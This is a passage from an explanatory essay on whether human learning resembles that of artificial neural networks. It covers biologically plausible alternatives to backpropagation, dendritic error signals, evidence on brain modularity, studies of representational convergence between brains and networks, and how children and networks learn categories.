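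*Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that feedback connections don't need to be exact copies of the forward ones. Its method, feedback alignment, which Shoji and colleagues later tested, uses random feedback connections. The forward connections gradually adapt to these until the errors sent back through them are useful.

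In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the separate pathway as well. The cortex has many feedback connections, which could nudge neurons towards the activity that would have given a better result. The difference between a neuron's activity with and without the nudge then approximates the error that backpropagation would have calculated for it. This difference is available at the neuron itself, so no part of the brain needs information about the whole network.

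Song and colleagues think the brain learns by what they call prospective configuration, in which neurons' activity first settles into a pattern that fits the outcome, and the connections then change to make that pattern more likely next time. In backpropagation, the connections change first and the neurons' activity changes as a result.

Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured its ear. It should now expect less sound and just as much smell. Suppose a single hidden neuron links the sight of the river to both expectations, and that its activity, both expectations and all three connection strengths equal 1. Backpropagation weakens the connection from the neuron to sound and the connection from sight to the neuron by the same amount. The expected smell also depends on the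 connection from sight to the neuron, so a small update lowers it by half as much as the expected sound, even though the smell was as predicted.

In a simple predictive coding network, the hidden neuron first settles at the activity $h$ that minimises

$$(h-1)^2+(h-0)^2+(h-1)^2$$

where the three terms are its mismatch with the sight, the missing sound and the smell. The minimum is at the average of 1, 0 and 1, so $h=2/3$. At that level the network expects too much sound and too little smell, so it weakens the sound connection and strengthens the smell connection. The expected smell now falls by only a seventh as much as the expected sound.

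Song and colleagues found similar benefits in simulations of larger networks, especially when the networks had to update after every experience, as animals do. Their two kinds of network make the same predictions when they have the same connections, so the differences come from the learning rule. Prospective configuration also reproduced behaviour from experiments on people and rats that backpropagation didn't. But Song and colleagues used small tasks, chosen because they resemble an animal's situation, and the results don't show that the rule would still be better at the scale of modern AI systems.

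The two proposals are also more similar than they sound. If the outcome shifts the network's activity only very slightly before the connections change, predictive coding networks make almost the same updates as backpropagation. Max and colleagues regard the two as closely related algorithms that researchers have mostly applied to different kinds of task. If the brain uses either, it follows some approximation to the gradient, though the approximation could affect what it learns from a few examples, as it does for the bear.

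### Error signals in dendrites

Until recently nobody had seen error signals in the brain that differ from neuron to neuron. To recognise one, researchers need to know whether a particular neuron should be more or less active, and for a skill like playing the piano they don't know this. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by designing the task themselves. They chose eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex and connected them to a display of stripes. Activity in half of the neurons turned the stripes towards a target angle, activity in the other half turned them away, and the mouse got a reward when the stripes reached the target. All six mice learned the task.

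The researchers recorded each neuron near its cell body and on its apical dendrite, a long branch that receives much of the feedback from other areas. They measured whether the dendrite's signal was stronger or weaker than expected from activity near the cell body. While the error was shrinking, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones, and while it was growing, the pattern reversed. If the brain sent every neuron the same message, the two groups' signals should have risen and fallen together. When the researchers used light to switch on inhibitory cells that dampen the dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and learning got worse.

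*Nature* published the study on 25 February 2026, according to MIT, where the team works. Mark Harnett, who led the team, calls it the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from signals tailored to individual neurons. The finding removes an old objection to backpropagation in the brain, that living tissue couldn't produce such precise signals.

Francioni and colleagues' experiment doesn't yet show that the brain does backpropagation. The signals were noisy. From the dendrites alone, the researchers could distinguish trials that were about to succeed from those about to fail with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The signals also tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, while classical backpropagation uses the error itself. The researchers don't know where the signals come from, or whether they change synapses or only help with the task at that moment. Dampening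 the dendrites could also have disrupted learning in some other way.

Modellers have explored both possibilities raised by the dendrite findings. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a network in which each dendrite computes an error by comparing excitation from above with local inhibition. Its design draws on experiments in which feedback from the cortex instructed learning in the hippocampus. In Max and colleagues' model, separate neurons in the upper layers of cortex carry the errors instead. In their simulations, earlier models that compute errors in dendrites stopped working beyond two brain areas, while theirs scaled to many. We have good evidence that mouse cortex contains something like neuron-specific errors, and several working theories of how it uses them, but nobody has run the mouse experiment on a person.

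### Many modules or one learning machine?

Even a full account of the brain's learning rule wouldn't tell us how much of the mind is learned. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised the view that the mind is a collection of evolved programs for specific jobs, such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. If that is right, human learning is full of peculiarities that engineers have no reason to copy. Cannell holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks the genome supplies the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that the brain learns every significant mental algorithm.

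Cannell's case begins with the small size of the genome, which has about 3 billion letters worth two bits each. Even if all of it described the brain, there would be only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses, too few for a wiring diagram. The genome must instead encode general recipes that are used over and over. Vernon Mountcastle noticed decades ago that the cortex has much the same structure everywhere, which suggests it is built this way. The genome's size rules out a brain that evolution wired connection by connection, but it leaves room for modules, because a few million bits, less than a thousandth of the genome, could hold many short special-purpose recipes.

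Experiments with rewired brains give more direct evidence. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma and others reported using surgery on newborn ferrets to redirect signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. It developed neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Blind people have learned a crude kind of vision from a device that presses patterns onto the tongue. Others navigate by clicking and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in what would normally be the visual cortex.

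Cannell's critics reply that the ferret's cortex might only have switched between programs it already had, and that none of these people acquired a new sense. Human echolocation is much worse than a bat's, and it reuses an existing ability to locate sounds. I think this is a fair objection to the word "universal", but the critics still concede that a large part of the cortex can take on work it didn't evolve to do.

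But a calf can walk within hours of birth, far too soon to have learned how. Cannell attributes this to innate circuits in the brainstem and nearby regions, which he thinks make up at most 5% of the human brain's circuitry. Critics also point out that the same functions are found in the same places in nearly everyone's cortex. Cannell replies that each function has a best location given the brain's shape and inputs, so similar brains will learn similar layouts.

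Language is harder to settle. Adults who suffer damage to certain areas on the left side of the brain often never recover normal speech, which suggests that those areas are special. Cannell argues that language takes about ten years to learn the first time, so nobody should expect a damaged adult brain to relearn it quickly. Children who lose the same areas around birth usually learn to speak fairly well using the right side, which supports his view.

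Parrots are a better test, because they can learn to say words and cats can't, even though cats have much larger brains. When a critic raised this, Cannell offered to bet that parrots have more neurons than cats in the relevant regions. He then found counts showing that large parrots have as many neurons in their forebrains as many monkeys have in their cortex, because bird brains are so densely packed. A cat's cortex has only about 300 million. But chimpanzees have about 6 billion neurons in their cortex and still can't learn to talk. Parrots, songbirds and people have a direct pathway from the forebrain to the neurons that control the voice. Chimpanzees have at most a weak one, and their general learning ability doesn't make up for the lack of this small piece of wiring.

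Cannell seems closer to the truth about the cortex, and his critics seem closer about the rest of the brain. This moderately strengthens the case for using humans as evidence about AGI, since the cortex does most of the learning relevant to that comparison. But a few innate circuits can greatly affect what a general learner learns, by determining what it attends to, what it can control and what it finds rewarding.

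### Are people general learners?

In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky argued that people aren't fully general, because if they were, they would be as good at coding as at football, throwing or running. On this view, evolution tuned people for some tasks, and a mind without that tuning could be far better at the others.

Pope replied that evolution gave people a learning process biased towards skills that mattered for survival, not the skills themselves. He compares this process to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers developed it for language, but almost the same design also learns to recognise images and process audio, so it would be odd to call it specialised for language. People can also choose what they learn from, for example by reading a book about an unfamiliar problem or running experiments.

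Practice also confounds Yudkowsky's comparison. An adult writing their first program has already spent twenty years moving their limbs. To separate the learning algorithm from the training data, we would need people with equal practice at coding and football, and a common scale for comparing the two skills. Computers' performance isn't a neutral scale, because computers have their own strengths. The remark is still probably partly right, since people have innate circuits for balance and movement but none for programming.

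Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, comes closer to proving that people aren't general learners. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can, so people aren't general if some machine can learn even one task that no person can. His candidates include telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke, and working out passwords from the sound of typing. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that people are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of points but so bad at finding the longest that a very simple rule does better.

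Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but neighbouring fibres no longer carry neighbouring parts of the image. LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people. He is probably right, because visual cortex has mostly local connections, which bias it towards local patterns. The rewired ferrets don't contradict him, because their nerve fibres kept roughly their normal order. Convolutional networks have a similar bias, but Goldblum and colleagues found that they can still learn quite well from data in which neighbouring values have no special relationship.

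The argument works, but Yampolskiy's definition is so strict that probably nothing could meet it, given the no-free-lunch theorem. He suggests that an AI could get around the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. But it would need a rule for choosing, and the theorem applies to that rule too.

LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had the same argument in public in December 2025. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said the brain is an approximate Turing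 machine whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was more impressed that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all.

LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but think that even if brains were, limits on memory, time and attention would leave people able to handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

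Goldfeder and colleagues have the better argument on this point. A laptop with no learning software is also an approximate Turing machine, so being one doesn't make something a good learner. How well something learns depends on how much experience and time it needs. But Goldfeder and colleagues give every problem equal weight when they refer to a "tiny fraction of possible problems", and Hassabis is right that people do well on a very wide range of the problems that come up, including many their ancestors never faced.

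The two sides disagree more about how to describe human abilities than about what people can do. People count as general in the loose sense that the outlier argument needs, but their strengths and weaknesses are a poor guide to an AGI's. For example, people find tidying a kitchen much easier than playing championship chess, but a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, decades before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen.

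### What other animals share

If human learning were an outlier even among animals, we would expect the human brain to have unusual parts or an unusual design. Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolved brains into a liquid, counted the cell nuclei, and found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex. That number is exceptional, but it is roughly what one would expect of a primate brain of that size. In rodents, by contrast, neurons get larger as the brain gains more of them, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of more than 30 kilograms.

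We can't yet judge an animal's intelligence from its neuron count, even in the cortex alone. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. This fits the idea that cortical neurons matter most for intelligence. The long-finned pilot whale doesn't fit, because one count gave its cortex about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number. However, that count used a different method, and whales may be more intelligent than we can tell.

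Crows and parrots solve problems about as well as many monkeys, though their forebrains lack the layered cortex of mammals. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. In 2025 Fernando García-Moreno and others compared how the brains of chickens, geckos and mice develop. They found that birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing sensory information, but the neurons in them form in different places and at different times, under the control of different genes. These circuits therefore seem to have evolved more than once.

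This supports Pope's view that few designs work well, but the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had neurons, dopamine and a forebrain. Another 2025 comparison found that the two groups' inhibitory neurons are still very similar. So birds and mammals converged on how their circuits are arranged, but they more likely inherited the reward system, and perhaps the rules by which synapses change, from that ancestor.

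Octopuses are a more independent case because their last common ancestor with people lived well over 500 million years ago and was probably something like a small worm. An octopus has about half a billion neurons, most of them in its arms, and can learn to tell shapes apart and open jars. In the lobe it uses for memory, synapses strengthen with use much as they do in a mammal's hippocampus, although the chemistry is partly different. Perhaps, then, any brain made of neurons will change its synapses in response to experience. But this doesn't show that octopuses replay memories or send error signals to individual neurons, and few people have looked for either.

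The clearest difference between people and other animals is in how they learn from each other. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and others gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. In another experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten used both useful and pointless steps to show children and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box. When the box was transparent, so that the pointless steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees skipped them but the children still copied them.

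Copying everything is a poor way to learn to open a box, but it works well for acquiring a culture, because most of what people know, from cooking cassava safely to long division, is useful long before they understand why it works. Octopuses grow up alone, so each generation has to start again, and they usually live only a year or two. People have a childhood of nearly twenty years and can learn what earlier generations discovered. Much of the gap between people and other animals may therefore come from differences in the data they learn from.

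Differences in experience can't fully explain why people learn so much more language than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees raised in human homes still learned far less than children do. Several families have raised them, some alongside their own children. Viki, whom Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up in the 1940s and 1950s, learned to say about four words after years of training. Later chimpanzees learned many more words in sign language, which doesn't depend on control of the voice, but they rarely combined them into anything like a sentence. These chimpanzees had much of the experience a human child has, and their brains had dopamine neurons and a cortex built on the same plan as ours. They lacked some combination of a larger cortex, a longer childhood and whatever makes children want to copy and talk to the people around them. Nobody knows how much each of these contributes.

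## Do artificial networks come to represent the world as brains do?

Pope's argument from convergence can be expressed as a probability. Suppose evolution and engineers each reached one of $N$ equally good solutions at random. The chance that both reached the same one would be $1/N$, so a match would be strong evidence that $N$ is small and that the human solution isn't an outlier.

Learning rules are hard to observe in a living brain, so most of the research compares representations, the internal patterns of activity by which a brain or network encodes an input. Artificial networks weren't developed entirely independently of the brain. The convolutional networks that dominated computer vision in the 2010s descend from a 1980 model that Kunihiko Fukushima based on the visual cortex, though the brain had much less influence on the design of transformers.

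### How to compare a brain with a network

The most common method tests whether a network's activity can predict a brain's. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, used brain scans of eight people who each looked at 10,000 photographs. The scanner measures activity in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. The researchers showed the same photographs to DINOv3, a vision network from Meta, and recorded the activity of its units. They then looked for the weights $W$ that minimise

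$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $X$ holds the network's activity for each photograph and $Y$ holds the brain's. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because with so many units to combine, the fit could otherwise match random noise. Finally, they used $W$ to predict the brain's responses to photographs they had left out of the fit, and correlated the predictions with the real responses. A score of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean that the network's activity was no help.

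Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between responses to different things, so the researcher never has to match individual units to individual voxels. For example, a brain area's responses to a dog and a wolf might differ by 1 unit, to a dog and a car by 4, and to a wolf and a car by 5. If the distances for the same pairs in a network are 2, 9 and 9, the correlation between the two lists is 0.97.

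Linear prediction is a more lenient test than comparing distances. Suppose a network encodes everything a brain area does, but also strongly encodes whether a photograph was taken indoors. The fit can give that extra information zero weight and still predict the brain area perfectly. But indoor and outdoor photographs will be far apart in the network and not in the brain area, so the distances won't match. A high prediction score therefore shows that the brain area's information can be easily read from the network, but the network may contain much else.

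### Evidence that networks become brain-like

Daniel Yamins and others made these comparisons popular about a decade ago. They found that a network trained only to recognise objects predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, better than a network trained directly to predict it. This is surprising if the brain's solution is one of many, because the object labels contain nothing about neurons.

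Raugel and colleagues trained versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabelled images, from scratch so they could change one factor at a time. Averaged over voxels, the network's score for matching brain activity rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The scores are low partly because brain scans are noisy. The network's early layers best matched early visual areas, and its later layers best matched areas further forward in the brain. The match with early visual areas also developed first during training.

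The training images mattered too. The researchers trained three otherwise identical networks on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope pictures of cells. The network trained on ordinary photographs became the most brain-like.

The results for language are impressive but harder to interpret. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and others compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity in people reading or hearing sentences. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, and on some recordings the best models did about as well as the noise in the data allowed. But in 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and others showed that the usual way of splitting such recordings puts neighbouring moments into both the training and test sets. Brain activity drifts slowly, so under this split a trivial model that encodes only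 which moments were close together in time can beat a language model.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The vision models received the photographs and the language models received captions. Models that performed better were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for the 36 language models and 0.53 for the 594 vision models. In the models followed through training, similarity to the brain rose before performance did. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher capabilities, though this order alone doesn't show that they are necessary.

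The best evidence on what networks share comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They summarised how each of 162 vision models groups 22,248 pictures of objects, using 50 dimensions per model. One dimension might be high for animals and another for red things. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. People could make sense of nearly all of the most widely shared dimensions, which mostly corresponded to kinds of objects such as animals or food, but could make no sense of 78% of the least shared ones. Models with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of monkeys' neurons and people's judgments of which objects are similar. Differences in architecture, training objective and training data didn't explain which dimensions were shared.

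Artificial networks do seem to share a common core of dimensions, and it looks like ours. But the dimensions peculiar to one model contributed about as much to how that model groups pictures as the shared ones did, so a network can have the whole common core and still differ substantially from other networks.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) makes the boldest claim about convergence, that neural networks with different objectives, and even different kinds of data, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The paper compares this to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, images and text are different shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should recover the same structure.

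"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks to converge on similar representations. A representation that works for many tasks has to satisfy more constraints, so there are fewer possible ones. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one. Networks are also biased toward simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. If these reasons are right, they should also apply to brains, which have to do many things in the same world.

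To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They used a vision model to find the ten pictures most similar to each picture, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher against vision models, up to 0.16. At that score, the lists share between one and two of their ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a strong match with some noise or a poor match with most of the differences still to explain.

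Two critiques from 2026 make the second answer more likely. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks have more dimensions in which to match by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare (144 for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks), and researchers usually report the best match.

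Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculating the score many times. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

or zero if the raw score $s$ is below $\tau$. A raw score of 0.6 with $\tau=0.5$ thus falls to 0.2. For one popular measure of overall similarity, centered kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation with language ability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which things are near each other, but not on the distances.

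This correction also matters for Shen and colleagues' result, because they used CKA. Better language models tend to be wider and deeper, so part of the 0.89 correlation may come from the same artefact.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even the agreement on neighbours may reflect only broad categories. With only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles in the set, which any reasonably good model will find. With millions, the vision model might pick cars in the same pose, while the language model might pick captions that mention the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of pictures to 15 million, the overlap for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that learned from the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Longer captions increased the overlap at first,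 but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models have also stopped following the trend that Huh and colleagues reported.

I think only a much weaker form of the hypothesis holds. Networks that learn about our world form similar broad categories whether they learn from pictures or text, but how they organise the details depends on their training data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the shared representation would be.

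Huh and colleagues also raise a problem with using convergence to argue that people are typical. Researchers often want AI to reason and perform like people, and they favour designs that suit the available chips. Networks could therefore converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Do better networks keep getting more brain-like?

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, find that networks' match with the brain has not kept improving as the networks have. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict neural and behavioural data, the best fits to monkeys' inferotemporal cortex improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. At that point the networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons'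 responses, and more accurate networks have explained less. This suggests that there is more than one good way to see, since otherwise the match should have kept improving.

Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of monkey recordings, using hundreds of networks. EVA-02, a 2023 network that surpasses people on ImageNet, fits the neurons there about as well as a small network from 2019. The team also asked people to mark the parts of pictures that help identify an object, and compared these with the parts that most affect each network's decision. This match also peaked and then got worse. Some accurate networks relied on backgrounds or even watermarks.

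The watermarks suggest that part of the extra accuracy comes from quirks of the test rather than better vision. Linsley and colleagues also adjusted the networks in their second comparison specifically for ImageNet, which can make a network's representations less general. Huh and colleagues saw this when a vision model trained with captions became less similar to language models after training on ImageNet. Their hypothesis applies only to systems trained for many tasks, so the decline doesn't refute it.

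Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that human vision is the only good solution. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the parts of pictures that people had marked, the networks' fit to monkey neurons improved. Networks can learn to see more as we do, but training for accuracy alone doesn't reliably teach them to.

Raugel and colleagues found the opposite trend. Their larger networks fit the brain better, but the effect was tiny. Going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average score only from 0.096 to 0.107. The studies also differ in almost everything that might matter, including species, brain areas, training and recording method, so both results may be right.

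The scores used to compare models with brains may also be too coarse to settle the question. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. Very different models tied for the best score in most brain areas. When the score was based on linear prediction, the top models often predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

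Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Activity in one person's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area for vision, predicts activity in the same area of another person's brain well and in other areas less well. This pattern is very consistent between people, so a model of primary visual cortex should reproduce it. No model matched the pattern as closely as another person's brain did, and some of the highest-scoring models matched it especially poorly. A network that predicts every visual area about equally well probably represents the video in a rich, general way rather than copying any one stage of the brain's processing.

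Training may matter little to how well a network predicts primary visual cortex. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that a network trained on object labels predicts this area only modestly better than one with random weights, and that hand-designed filters predict it substantially better than learned models do.

### Pictures that only a network would confuse

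All of these comparisons use natural images or videos. A network and a brain could respond alike to every photograph and still differ on stranger inputs. One way to look for such differences is to use metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. For instance, a screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, and our eyes can't distinguish the mixture from pure yellow light.

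Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for artificial networks by adjusting an image until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as, say, a photograph of a dog. If the network ignores the same differences that people do, the new image should still look like a dog. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could often recognise metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise. People sorted these into 16 categories with close to chance accuracy. Speech networks had the same problem. Adversarial training, in which a network practises on images altered to fool it, reduced the problem most but didn't eliminate it.

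Later work has confirmed the result for single networks and suggests an explanation. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generated images that matched the activity of several networks at once, and these could look natural and recognisable. This fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that people can make sense of the dimensions networks share, but mostly not of those peculiar to a single network. The search method also matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked for images that differ as much as possible from the original without changing the network's response, and other networks classified these far more accurately than ordinary metamers from the same late layers.

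Metamers are stronger evidence that networks and brains differ than a mediocre prediction score is, because noise in a brain scan can't explain them. They also make it easier to picture an AGI that matches people on every test but differs from them elsewhere.

### The dispute over grid cells

When a rat explores a room, some neurons in its entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, fire at points that form a triangular grid across the floor. These grid cells seem to help the rat keep track of its position. In 2018, *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* and a DeepMind paper both reported that networks trained to track position developed grid-like units. This looked like an ideal case of convergence because a triangular grid is such a specific and unexpected solution.

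In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained a very large number of such networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grids. The grids depended on details of the training target, which was usually the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each fire around one location. In the setups they examined, grids appeared when each simulated cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a dip, and the width of the peak determined the spacing of the grid. The activity of real place cells doesn't have such a regular shape, so choosing that target in effect built much of the result into the training.

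Ben Sorscher and others, who had built some of the earlier models, replied that their theory predicts which settings produce grids, and that many of Schaeffer's failures came from settings where it predicts none. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but in making it they concede that needing to track position isn't enough to produce grid cells. In 2023 Schaeffer, Fiete and others obtained grids without simulated place cells by training networks to have several general properties of a good code for position. They took those properties from earlier theories of grid cells, however, so existing ideas about grid cells guided this search too. The dispute continues, and a 2026 review is titled *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*

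The same problem could affect other cases of convergence. Researchers who try many settings and publish the most brain-like network will find a match even if brain-like networks are rare. To estimate how rare they are, we need to know how many networks did the task just as well without resembling the brain.

### The same answer from different algorithms

Even a perfect match between representations wouldn't show that a brain and a network learn in the same way. The two learners described earlier knew only that an apple and a pear cost 10 together, and their update rules led one to prices of 5 and 5 and the other to 3 and 7. If both also learn that two apples cost 6, only one pair of prices fits. If they keep training, both will end up at 3 and 7, and nobody could tell from those prices which rule each learner used.

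Similarly, if the world's structure largely determines what a good representation looks like, many learning algorithms will arrive at similar representations. Earlier models had learned grid cells with backpropagation, and *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) obtained them with predictive coding. In the visual cortex model from 2026, there was no sign that simplifying how the network assigns credit for errors made it less similar to the brain.

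A match between representations is therefore only weak evidence about the algorithm. Suppose we think it equally likely that a network's learning algorithm is like the brain's or unlike it. If similar algorithms would produce matching representations 90% of the time and different ones 80% of the time, seeing a match raises the probability of a similar algorithm only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.8}\approx 53\%.$$

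These numbers are invented, but the more the data determine the solution, the closer the two percentages get and the less we can learn about the algorithm from a match.

Pope can't use matching representations to show that human learning is typical. But even if human learning is very unusual, it doesn't follow that an AGI would divide up the world in an alien way. How a system represents things also doesn't determine what it wants, since someone who loves dogs and someone who is terrified of them can be equally good at recognising one.

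## Do people and artificial networks learn in the same way, and from how much experience?

We can infer little from similar representations about how a brain and a network learned, so we also have to compare the mistakes they make while learning, what they forget and how much experience they need. Psychologists have started giving people and artificial networks the same tasks. They have found that people make many of the same mistakes as networks and forget in similar circumstances. But people seem to need far less experience, which is the best evidence that human learning is unusual.

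### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Young children usually distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish birds from fish. They can also make little progress for a long time and then improve abruptly. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows that a very simple network does both, and explains why.

Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. It has one hidden layer between input and output. This layer changes how the network learns, but it doesn't let the network compute anything that direct connections couldn't, because each unit only adds up its weighted inputs.

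Saxe and colleagues break the training data down into modes. Each mode is a distinction between items together with the properties that go with it, for example animals, which move, versus plants, which have roots. Its strength $s$ measures how much of the data it accounts for. Let $a$ be how much of the mode the network has learned so far, which starts near 0 and rises to $s$. The network learns a mode through two connections in a row, and if each has strength $w$, then $a=w^2$. Gradient descent strengthens each connection in proportion to the remaining error, $s-a$, and to the strength of the other connection. It follows that

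$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the overall speed. Starting from a small value $a_0$, the solution is

$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}.$$

This curve is S-shaped. At first both connections are weak, so the mode barely grows, but as each gets stronger it speeds up the other. Learning a mode takes roughly $(\tau/s)\ln(s/a_0)$, so the network learns strong modes first. Without a hidden layer, each mode would have only one connection, which would grow at a rate of $(s-a)/\tau$, and the network would learn all the modes at about the same time.

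Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark and petals). The animal–plant mode then has strength $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73), and the canary–salmon mode has strength 1. If every mode starts at 0.001, then at time $3\tau$ the network has learned 95% of the animal–plant distinction but only 29% of the canary–salmon one. A network without the hidden layer would have learned 95% of both.

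At that point the network also rates the salmon's ability to fly at 0.34, where 0 means that an item can't fly and 1 means that it can. It has learned that some animals fly, but not yet how birds differ from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare this error with children's belief that worms have bones, a belief they can't have learned from direct experience. The network without a hidden layer never makes this kind of error.

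According to the theory, any learner should develop this way if it has more than one layer, starts with weak connections, corrects its errors gradually and learns about a world in which categories contain smaller categories. None of these conditions is specific to brains, so an AGI might well share this feature of human learning. The theory is weaker evidence that the brain uses gradient descent, because it matches children's development only qualitatively and other error-correcting rules might produce the same order. Zhang (2025) found a similar pattern within a single experiment, in which adults learning new categories picked up simple functions before complex ones, as networks do, and fell back on the simple ones when they had to classify unfamiliar examples.

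Gwern Branwen (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, objects that children develop in spurts, while large networks seem to learn much more smoothly. The two may be more alike than they look. A large network learns a huge number of distinctions at different times, so its average error can fall smoothly even if it learns each one abruptly. Developmental psychologists usually test one skill at a time, which makes a jump easier to see.

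### Learning one thing after another

People can learn French and then Spanish without losing their French, while networks tend to overwrite what they learned earlier. *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018) tested this difference on several hundred adults, who learned by trial and error which trees to plant in each of two gardens. The tree's leafiness mattered in one garden, and its number of branches mattered in the other. Some people practised one garden for a long time before starting on the other, and some switched between them at random. Everyone then took a test that mixed the two gardens.

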